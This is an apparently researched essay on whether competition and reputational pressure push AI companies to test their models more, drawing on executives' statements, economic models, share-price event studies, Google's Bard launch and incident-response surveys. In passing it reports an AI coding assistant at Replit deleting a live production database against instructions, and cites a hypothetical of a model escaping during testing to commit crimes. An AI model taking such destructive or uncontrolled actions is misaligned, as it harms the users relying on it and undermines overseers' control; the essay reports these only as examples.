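# Does market pressure for reputation and reliability make companies test AI more?

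## The claim and the reasoning behind it

AI companies decide how thoroughly to test their products, as long as they meet legal requirements. Before releasing a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or assistant), a company can test it on thousands of sample tasks, hire people to try to make it misbehave, and estimate how much damage it could do if misused. This work costs money and delays the release. A company that skips some of it can sell sooner and at a lower price, though a failure could erase that advantage.

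On one view, competition pushes companies to test more. A public failure damages a company's reputation and drives away customers who have other suppliers, so a company with rivals has a reason to find its failures before its customers do. The weaker version of this claim is that companies test more when they compete for customers than they would if those customers had nowhere else to go. The stronger version is that they test enough, so nobody needs to make them do it. A sound argument for the weaker version may not support the stronger one.

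### Anthropic's case for it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued openly for years that the market rewards safety. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it with safety as its declared purpose. In 2026 a student interviewer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, how a safety company copes with having to earn revenue. She answered that the two aims conflict less than people expect, and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk, and that none of them is asking for a model that hallucinates more (states falsehoods as facts) or produces harmful answers.

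Amodei then qualified this claim, saying that safety and revenue had been fully aligned "until pretty recently", but that models now improve so fast that "the tension is about time". Her example was Mythos, a new class of model that Anthropic held back from general release because attackers could have used it for cyber warfare. Customers wanted it anyway, and she described telling them to wait as uncomfortable. Here, customer demand was a pressure against caution, and the company relied on its mission to justify the delay.

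Her colleagues have made the same argument more bluntly. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, quotes the co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company's "essential bet" is that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, says the company has found "synergies" between its safety research and the models that large firms want to buy. Kate Jensen, who runs its Americas operation, said that the question for customers is simply whether the model does what they asked it to do. All of them can cite Anthropic's fast-growing sales to businesses as evidence.

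The people making this claim are praising their own product, and they have also described the market in much darker terms. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a finished chatbot and chose to keep testing it. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was an immediate success. Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do. According to Perrigo, Amodei thinks the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. In February 2026 he still described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. He added that Anthropic's safety work makes the pressure harder to bear, which would not be the case if that work earned back its full cost.

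### What the words mean

Part of the difficulty is that Daniela Amodei uses "safe" in two senses in her answer. One is reliability, as when a model hallucinates less and so is a better product for the person paying for it. The other is preventing harm to others, including people who may never have heard of Anthropic, as when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. The argument from customer demand supports the first kind of safety much better than the second, and the two need separate terms.

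From here on, *testing* means everything a company does to learn how its system behaves and what could go wrong with it. This includes validation, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. (NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising the framework that contains these definitions.) Testing also includes risk assessment, which means estimating how likely a system's failures are and how bad they would be.

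*Reliability* is how consistently a system does what its user wants in ordinary use. *Safety* is a low risk of harm to anyone, whether or not they are a customer. The definition that NIST adopts covers danger to life, health, property or the environment, without reference to who bought the system. *Reputation* is what buyers and others expect of a company's future products, given its past conduct. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) uses the word in nearly this sense, treating reputation as an expectation of quality.

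Reliability and safety often coincide. Replit sells an AI assistant that writes and runs software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant deleted a production database, the live records of a working system, despite instructions not to. The tool was unreliable, and the customer was harmed as a result. Testing the assistant for destructive commands improves both reliability and safety, and the company has a commercial reason to do it because a harmed customer can cancel.

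A more reliable AI is not necessarily safer when the user is the danger. Kahn reports that Anthropic's threat intelligence team caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies. A more reliable Claude would have been more useful to both groups. The victims were not Claude's users, so they could not put pressure on Anthropic by cancelling a subscription.

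Engineers in older industries already distinguish reliability from safety. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly four decades, lists the belief that reliable systems are safe as a common misconception. Her example is a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals while polluting the area around it. She also warns that tests can show that software meets its requirements but not whether the requirements are right, and in her experience nearly all software-related accidents start with the requirements. A company that spends heavily on testing can therefore end up improving mostly reliability rather than safety.

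Even reliability has improved slowly. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks and scored how consistent they were, how well they coped with disturbances and how well they predicted their own failures. Accuracy rose over that period, but reliability barely changed, and the leading companies' models scored similarly. This fits poorly with the claim, because users complain most about unreliability. It was the top concern in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which the study cites. If customers' complaints drive companies' efforts, reliability should improve first. However, the study didn't measure how much companies spend on testing, and slow progress may only mean that the problem is hard.

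### Why the incentive may be weak in AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, covers both sides of the question. It begins with the case that market pressure encourages safety. Suppose a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers know too, either in advance or from seeing what happens to other buyers. If buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference, an unsafe product will sell poorly or at a lower price. The company's reputation will also suffer, and lawsuits and new regulation may follow. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good reason to take care. With perfect information and a well-functioning market, it would spend the amount on safety that is best for society.

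They doubt whether AI meets these conditions. A buyer cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software. Buyers could learn from failures, but only after the harm is done, and some of it may be irreversible. Developers don't fully understand their models either, because neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company will therefore test too little even if it has no wish to cheat.

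AI can also harm third parties. When a court uses software to estimate which defendants are dangerous, a biased estimate hurts the defendant rather than the court that bought the software. Economists call the part of a loss that the responsible company does not bear an *externality*, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such losses. Some of these harms, such as a general decline of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to a single company.

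Other industries use regulation to close such gaps. The three authors thought AI would be hard to regulate well, because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail and companies can move abroad. They also considered that AI might advance in sudden leaps. A company that moved years ahead of its rivals in one leap might no longer need a good reputation with customers, and market pressure would come too late to discipline it.

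All of this would apply even to a company with no competitors. Competition adds a further problem because it makes speed more valuable. When one developer cuts its safety work to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs, and all of them can end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, yet they don't race to the bottom in this way. The authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

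They acknowledge that their argument needs at least a moderate first-mover advantage (a lasting gain from releasing before others do), and that latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. The argument is based on economic theory. In 2019 hardly anyone was selling general-purpose AI to the public, so the paper's claims about AI buyers are forecasts.

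### How much testing pays

A company that cares only about profit will not test until nothing can go wrong. It stops when another million dollars of testing would save less than a million dollars of expected losses. Write *t* for what the company spends on testing, *p(t)* for the chance of a serious failure given that spending, and *L* for the *private loss*, meaning what the failure costs the company itself in sales, share value, fines and damages. The company then chooses *t* to make

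*p(t)L + t*

as small as possible. The first term is risk in the engineer's sense, probability times severity. Rabanser and colleagues build their safety score on the same product, except that their severity is harm done and *L* is only the company's share of it.

In an invented case, with amounts in millions of dollars, *p = 0.2/(1 + t)* and *L = 45*. Without testing, the chance of failure is one in five.

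| Spending on testing | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.00 | 9.00 |

The first million cuts expected losses by 4.5 million and the second by 1.5 million, so both are worth spending. The third would save only 0.75 million, less than it costs. The total *9/(1 + t) + t* is smallest where *9/(1 + t)² = 1*, which gives *t = 2*. The company is left with a one-in-fifteen chance of a serious failure and has no financial reason to reduce it further.

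For this curve, the company's best level of spending on testing is *√(0.2L) − 1*, where *L* is its private loss from a failure. It would spend 1 if that loss were 20 and nothing if it were 5 or less, even though the harm to the world could be the same in every case. Anything that reduces *L* also reduces testing, such as customers never hearing of the failure or victims being unable to sue.

The example can also account for Daniela Amodei's remark about time. If each million spent on testing also delays the release enough to lose another million in sales, testing costs the company twice as much, and the best level of testing drops from 2 million to about 1.1 million.

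A single figure for *L* also hides how much losses vary between failures. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field's methods, the failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) commonly have a heavy tail, meaning that most do little damage and a few are catastrophic. If nine failures in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 450, the average loss is still 45. But a company worth 200 can lose no more than 200, so the average loss it faces is 20, and its testing falls from 2 to 1. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company whose losses stop at its ability to pay will probably give the worst outcomes too little weight.

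### Reputation as a bond

For a company that depends on repeat customers, much of *L* is future sales. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when the prospect of losing those sales is enough to keep a seller honest if no court will enforce its promises. They study *experience goods*, products whose quality buyers learn only by using them. To expose the seller as much as possible, they assume that buyers know who made each product and share everything they learn, so a firm that passes off a poor product as a good one to a single customer loses every future buyer of its good products.

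This is not enough under perfect competition, because the price of a high-quality product falls to what it costs to make. An honest firm then makes no profit, so it loses nothing if it is shut out of the market. It will therefore cheat, buyers will foresee this, and nobody will pay for high quality. Firms will stay honest only if the price stays far enough above cost that their future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

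High profits attract new firms, and in the model these firms compete the profit away by spending on things that are worthless without customers' trust, such as a brand or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler liken this spending to collateral, because the firm has already put up the money and will lose it if it breaks its word. Expensive commercials are one of their examples, since buyers can see that the firm has spent the money and can recover it only through future sales. Competition can therefore either support or weaken the claim about AI. It gives customers other companies to switch to, but a price war can shrink the profit margin that a company loses when they leave.

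Shapiro worked out how large the margin has to be in a 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, and its 1983 journal version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. A seller with a good name can make the shoddiest version for one period, sell it at the full price and disappear. To deter this, the price must equal the cost of the good version plus the interest rate times the amount saved by making the shoddy version. If the good version costs 10, the shoddy one costs 6, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the price has to be 10.4. A seller who cheats then makes 4.4 once, while an honest seller makes 0.4 now and 0.4 every year after, which is also worth 4.4 at that interest rate.

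That calculation assumes that buyers always find out. Shapiro also considers features that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as safety features. The required margin is then divided by the chance that buyers notice. If they notice one time in four, the seller in the example needs a margin of 1.6.

The same reasoning applies to a decision about testing. Skipping a set of tests saves a company *s*, once. If buyers find out, which happens with probability *d*, the company loses its *quality premium* *q*, the extra yearly profit that it earns because people trust it. At interest rate *r*, a yearly sum *q* that goes on indefinitely is worth *q/r* today. So testing pays if

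*s < dq/r*.

Suppose the tests cost $10 million, a good reputation earns the company a premium of $2 million a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The reputation is then worth $20 million. If buyers would detect skipped tests with probability 0.8, skipping them saves $10 million but carries an expected loss of $16 million, so the company tests. If the probability is 0.3, the expected loss is only $6 million, and the company skips them. Testing is worth the money to the company only if the probability is above 0.5. The product is equally safe in both cases, and the company's choice changes only because buyers are less likely to detect the omission.

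The result also depends on the interest rate and on how soon sales suffer. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, the good name is worth 10 million, and the tests are no longer worth their cost even at a detection rate of 0.8. A company that doubts it will survive the next few years discounts the future in roughly this way, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Dario Amodei saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". If the damage to sales began five years later, the 16 million at risk would shrink to 9.9 million in today's money, just under the cost of the tests. Shapiro's 1982 article concluded more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag.

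Growth, however, strengthens the incentive to test. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm whose demand is rising has more to lose and needs a smaller margin to stay honest. If the premium in the example grew by 5 per cent a year, the good name would be worth 40 million, and testing would be profitable even at a detection rate of 0.3. AI companies have been growing far faster than that, which supports the claim. Selling a wide range of products can also strengthen the incentive, provided that customers let down by one product start avoiding the rest.

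### Five premises

None of these numbers comes from an actual AI company. Whether competition makes real companies test more depends on how large these quantities are in practice, and the claim rests on five assumptions about them. The stronger version of the claim needs all five, while the weaker version needs all but the second.

1. **Failures cost the company.** Customers leave, investors sell or courts award damages, on a scale that managers notice when they set the testing budget.
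2. **That cost covers the harm.** What the company loses is about as large as what everyone loses, including people who never bought the product.
3. **Buyers can tell good testing from bad.** They find out about skipped tests often enough, and soon enough, for the company to fear it.
4. **Buyers want what testing delivers.** They will pay extra for it, or at least stay for it, when a rival offers a lower price or a more capable model.
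5. **Rivalry rewards care more than speed.** A company gains more business by being trusted than it loses by releasing later.

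## What a public AI failure costs the company

The first premise is that a failure costs the company enough for its managers to notice. Much of that cost is hard to see from outside, because customers leave without giving a reason and companies seldom publish what they spent on repairs or settlements. Researchers therefore use share prices, which change within hours and reflect all the losses investors expect, from cancelled contracts to fines. The fall in market value is an estimate of *L*, the private loss that determined how much testing was worthwhile in the earlier example.

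### How an event study works

An *event study* compares a company's share return around some piece of news with the return that investors would have expected without it. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI assistant has been giving customers dangerous advice, and that the company selling it is worth $50 billion. The researcher first works out how the company's shares normally move with the market. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends fitting a straight line to about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the news. The slope of the line, *β*, measures how strongly the share follows the market, and the intercept, *α*, is its average return on days when the market stands still. The *abnormal return* is whatever the line cannot account for:

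*abnormal return = actual return − α − β × market return*

Let *α* be zero and *β* be 1.2, and take the day before the report, the day itself and the day after.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Report | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| After | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.9% | +0.7% |

The abnormal returns add up to −2.5 per cent, a loss of $1.25 billion for this company. But shares also move for no visible reason. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of one percentage point on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is about 1.7 points, so a fall of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Researchers therefore pool many events. With 100 unrelated failures, the standard error of the average is only 0.17 points, and chance would be very unlikely to produce an average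 fall of 2.5 points.

The method has limits, several of which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists. It works only for companies with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic had none during the years covered by the studies below. It measures the cost that investors expect, which may differ from the actual cost. Share price changes over a few days cannot show whether the damage lasts, and changes over a longer period may also reflect other news. The method also leaves out failures that never become public, which matter to a company deciding how much to test. If only one failure in four reaches the press, and the others cost nothing, the expected loss per failure is about $310 million rather than the full $1.25 billion.

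AI news often affects several companies at once, which also makes it harder to measure one company's loss. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a guide to this problem in shareholder lawsuits by the economic consultancy Brattle, uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, so a researcher who compares Intel with that index will overstate Intel's loss.

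### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is the broadest direct test of this cost. It is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, and it found that the companies lost value. Shares fell more at small firms than at large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

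This ordering fits the distinction between reliability and safety, because an inaccurate system fails the paying customer, while an unfair one often harms someone else. Investors seem to expect inaccuracy to cost the company more, so the pressure from share prices is strongest when failures hurt customers. The ordering is tentative, though, because the 120 events are split among four types, an average of only 30 each.

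The result for small firms is a problem for the claim that market pressure makes companies test AI more, because some of the most important developers are among the largest companies in the world. A chatbot's mistake matters little to a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software. The trend over time is more encouraging if it means that investors have begun to take AI failures seriously, but it could also mean that recent failures were worse or that the press now chooses different ones to cover.

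*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04 per cent for five American firms. Shares across the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. Firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flow than firms without them.

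Five firms are too few to support a general estimate of a 21 per cent average loss. One extreme case could produce most of that average. For example, four losses of 6 per cent and one of 81 per cent would give the same figure. By the usual test, an average of that size from five observations differs reliably from zero only if their standard deviation is below about 17 points. Even then, it would be weak evidence about banks in general. The comparison of bankruptcy risk has a different weakness, because firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents. The study is better evidence that an AI incident can coincide with a very large loss than that a typical incident causes one.

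### Cyber incidents as a check

Researchers have studied share prices after cyberattacks for over twenty years, and they have far more cyberattacks than AI failures to study. Cyberattacks resemble AI failures in the ways that matter here. Buyers cannot inspect a company's security, a public failure reveals something about it, and many of the victims are people whose data the company held.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 cyber-attacks on American listed firms between 2012 and 2022. The average firm lost $309.33 million in market value on the day of the report and $618.65 million over three days. Losses were larger when outlets such as CNN or the Financial Times covered the attack, and when the firm had not suffered one before. They were also larger at firms with stronger data privacy systems, as the theory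 of reputation as a bond predicts, since a company that people trust has more to lose.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied the same years in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* and reached a different conclusion. They also found a fall, averaging about 0.89 per cent. It easily passed the usual tests of statistical significance with conventional methods, but not after they corrected for two sources of false confidence.

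The first source is that news makes shares more volatile. A researcher who takes the normal variation from the quiet year before the event will underestimate how widely returns scatter around the event itself, and will mistake some of that scatter for an effect. The second is that the events are not independent. Attacked companies often resemble one another, and one attack can move the shares of many firms, so 776 incidents contain less information than 776 unrelated ones would. If the average correlation between events is *ρ*, the standard error of an average over *N* events grows by a factor of

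*√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)*.

With 776 events and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the standard error is about four times what it would be if the events were independent. A result that seemed to be four standard errors from zero would be only one away, which could easily be due to chance.

Both studies found that shares tend to fall, but they differ on whether the fall is distinguishable from noise. They used different news databases, and averages in dollars depend heavily on a few very large companies. Maréchal and colleagues put the median loss for American firms at $123 million, well under half the one-day average in the other study. On the invented testing curve used earlier, a private loss of $309 million would justify spending about $6.9 million on testing, and a loss of $123 million would justify about $4 million.

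Some effects remain after the correction. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches cost firms an average of 1.3 per cent of their value, or $1.9 billion, and that health companies lost 5.2 per cent. They found no reliable effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. The difference may reflect how badly each damages customers' trust, since a breach exposes customers' data while ransomware mainly disrupts the company's own work. Research they review also points to lasting losses in some cases: banks lost deposits after breaches, other companies lost sales, and the victims' shares did 3.5 per cent worse over the following year.

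Such losses may not make companies careful. The same review cites an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which Romanosky found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, roughly what a typical firm spent on IT security in a year. If most incidents cost so little, a firm that invests modestly in protection may be making a sensible choice for itself.

### Google's Bard error

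The best-known loss after an AI mistake shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, with an advertisement in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error two days after the announcement, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell from $108 to around $99 by midday, according to Fortune (2023). The company lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

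A Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed the fall in Google's share price to both the error and a Google event that failed to impress, which together fed worries that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had just said that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, and its office software. Microsoft's shares rose 3 per cent, according to The Conversation's *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots*. An event study cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together.

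Investors probably took Google's wrong answer about astronomy as a sign that the company had fallen behind in a race that threatened its search business, since they are unlikely to have thought that one error would cost it $100 billion. If so, they were punishing Google more for weakness against a rival than for carelessness, and a manager could reasonably have concluded that the company needed to move faster.

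The damage did not last. Alphabet's shares kept sliding at first, losing 18 per cent in all, according to The Irish Times' *Rumours of Google's search engine demise have been greatly exaggerated* (2023). But Red Herring's *Alphabet Shares Jump After AI-Focused Developer Conference* (2023) reports that they closed at $116.57 on 11 May, just after Google presented new AI products at its developer conference. That was well above the price before the error. Fortune reported that month that Alphabet had gained $160 billion in value within a week of the conference and caught up with peers such as Apple. By August, Bing had not taken any of Google's share of the search market, according to The Irish Times, so the customer losses investors had feared had not happened.

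The share price's recovery is as hard to interpret as its fall, because nobody knows where the shares would have stood in May if Bard had answered correctly. Still, within about three months of the mistake, investors rewarded Google for releasing more AI.

After Bard's error, Google said the mistake "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that a programme of trusted testers was starting that week, according to 9to5Google. Google had probably planned the programme before the error, since it started so soon afterwards. By the time Bard opened to the public in March, about 80,000 employees had tried it and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers, Fortune reported.

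Google released Bard despite what its testers found, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, a month after the $100 billion loss, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter.

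Gennai disputed that account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Bard 100 prompts soon after the launch, it got misinformation in 76 cases, according to an April report in Fortune.

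Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and its leaders had accepted more risk before the error. The loss in February did not reverse that decision. Google may well have tested Bard more because of the embarrassment, but there is no record of its earlier plans to compare. The case does show that testing and acting on the results are separate decisions, and that a large public loss can leave a company's response to test results largely unchanged.

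### What companies did after a failure

Bard is an extreme case, because most public chatbot failures have no visible effect on a company's value. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 well-documented failed conversations. They work at Giskard, which sells AI testing tools. In almost 90 per cent of the 68 cases, the main harm to the company that deployed the chatbot was to its reputation. The main harm was financial in only two cases, one of which was Bard.

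In 69 per cent of the incidents, the company did not change how the system operated. It patched the system in 19 per cent and shut it down in 12 per cent. The systems shut down included Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that denied the Holocaust, and Tessa, a health chatbot. These figures suggest that damage to its reputation alone often gives a company little reason to act.

The sample probably exaggerates how often reputation suffers, since Le Jeune and colleagues included only failures that somebody had made public. It may also miss some of the companies' responses, because newspapers won't report it when a firm quietly improves its tests for the next version without changing the one that failed. The sample covers only text chatbots, so it leaves out physical accidents such as the one that preceded the end of Cruise, a driverless taxi company.

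Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger survey of responses in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They gathered 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract and classify the actions reported afterwards. They started with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, but it left out much of what they found, so they added four categories: correcting or restricting a system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

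Between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one response from the added categories. Some of these responses, such as lawsuits and compensation, are costs to the company, while others, such as denial, are ways to protect its reputation without fixing anything. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need. This weakens the claim that reputation encourages testing, because a company worried about its reputation can spend money on finding faults or on contesting reports of them, and contesting them may be cheaper.

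Their data don't show which response is more common among AI developers. The entries include actions by regulators and other outsiders as well as by the company responsible, and the researchers did not check whether anyone kept the promises reported. A company that announces better testing therefore counts the same whether or not it improves its testing.

### Whether investors price the risk in advance

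Investors could also put pressure on careless companies before anything goes wrong. In finance, a risk is *priced* when investors earn a higher average return as compensation for holding shares exposed to it. This makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. If the risk of AI failures were priced, a company known for poor testing would pay more to raise money even in years without a failure.

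Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for such an effect using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025. She sorted their topics into seven risk domains, measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected news in a domain, and tested whether the most exposed shares earned more. Only four domains produced a usable measure, and only misinformation was consistently priced. Shares highly exposed to it earned about half a per cent a month more than those with low exposure, after adjustment for other known risks.

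The name of that domain is misleading. Its peaks mostly coincided with news about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear the rules for AI are. The result therefore provides little evidence about chatbots that make false statements. Shen could not test the domain that covers unsafe and failing AI systems, because it was one of the three without a usable measure.

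Even a complete test might not have found that investors demand a higher return in advance for the risk of a failure at one company. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies barely notices such a failure, and so has no reason to demand extra return for it. The company's share price can still fall sharply when the failure happens, so Shen's result is compatible with the losses that Song and colleagues measured.

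Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found more evidence that investors put pressure on companies before a failure happens. They used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, which cover data protection among other things. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the stocks of companies with low ratings returned 4 percentage points less than those of companies with high ratings. The gap was widest among companies more exposed to AI, and data privacy and security mattered most. Analysts revised their profit forecasts similarly for both groups, which is one reason Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of a disaster.

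Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology firms, so this evidence is about companies that use AI. The ratings also cover much more than testing. Over 2023 and 2024, an investor who bet on the low-rated companies with high AI exposure and against the high-rated ones would have earned around 55 per cent. In theory that return is the reward for accepting more risk, but a manager at a low-rated company would have seen two very good years after the two bad weeks, and may not have felt penalised for long.

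### From a lower share price to more testing

An event study can measure how much a fall in share price hurts shareholders, but not whether it leads the company to test more. For that to happen, managers must care about the loss, which depends on how they are paid and whether they could lose their jobs. They must also blame the loss on poor testing rather than on bad luck, hostile reporting or a slow release. Then they must decide that testing is a better use of money than lawyers, disclaimers or a new product to draw attention away from the failure.

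No published study appears to measure how much a company tested its AI before and after a failure. The nearest evidence comes from Jensen and Paine, whose work Maréchal and colleagues summarise. They followed American municipalities for 24 months after ransomware attacks. The municipalities' IT spending rose, and the interest rates on their bonds gradually fell. Jensen and Paine attribute the lower rates to a reduced risk of further attacks. This suggests that a failure can lead an organisation to protect itself better. But competition is an unlikely explanation, because residents cannot change municipalities as easily as customers change software. IT spending also covers far more than testing.

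Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali similarly suggest that repeat victims of cyberattacks lose less than first-time victims because companies change their policies and management after the first attack, which restores investors' confidence. But they infer those changes from share prices, which may have fallen less because investors were no longer surprised. A direct test would need to compare companies that had a public failure with similar companies that did not, using records of how much they spent on testing, how many people did it and how long each finished model waited for release.

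## Harms that do not come back to the company

A fall in share price measures what a failure costs shareholders and leaves out losses to people who neither owned shares nor bought the product. The second premise is that the company's loss is about as large as the *social loss*, the total loss to everyone, including the company.

In the earlier example, a failure would cost the company $45 million, so it spent $2 million on testing. Suppose the same failure would cost society a total of $500 million. With the same testing curve, the best level of spending for society is *√(0.2 × 500) − 1*, or $9 million.

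| Spending on testing ($m) | Chance of failure | Total cost to the company ($m) | Total cost to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 35.3 |
| 9 | 2% | 9.9 | 19.0 |

Raising spending on testing from 2 to 9 would save society as a whole $16.3 million but cost the company $4.9 million. A company that did the amount of testing that is best for society would be worse off than one that did none.

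Competition does little to close this gap. If rivals doubled the company's loss to $90 million, it would spend about $3.2 million on testing. That is more than before, which is consistent with the weaker version of the claim, but still far less than $9 million.

### Who bears the rest of the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. It argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One of its examples is an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims, who may never have used the system, suffer the psychological and social harm.

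Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. The market partly punishes a company for hurting its customers, even if nobody sues. But if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims are not customers who can stop buying from the company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, compares such accidents to pollution, where most of the pressure to prevent harm has to come from the law.

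Some harms to customers put little pressure on any one company. For example, users of generative AI have to spend time checking its answers for false statements. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that even perfect competition may not make companies bear this burden, because nearly every such system makes false statements and customers want the technology anyway. The argument seems too pessimistic here, since a company that made far fewer errors than its rivals could advertise that and win customers. It is stronger for the environmental damage that the paper also lists, because a customer who switches to a cleaner supplier gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

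### What companies tell their investors

Nobody has compared companies' own losses with society's losses across a large set of AI failures. Company filings offer indirect evidence. Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about their *material* risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Companies can face legal action for misleading statements in these filings, so the filings are a better guide than advertising to the harms they expect to pay for.

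This standard is called *financial materiality*. Its defenders argue that companies need to report only the risks that matter to investors, because harms to other people eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. That reason is the second premise in another form. The alternative, *impact materiality*, would also require companies to report harms to other people that never cost the company anything.

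*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies naming an AI risk rose from 4 per cent in filings for 2020 to 43 per cent in those for 2024. Companies most often named legal and competitive risks, and many of their descriptions were generic.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared the filings with harms that had happened. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination, fraud and security weaknesses. In samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the models' labels agreed closely with those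 of a human coder.

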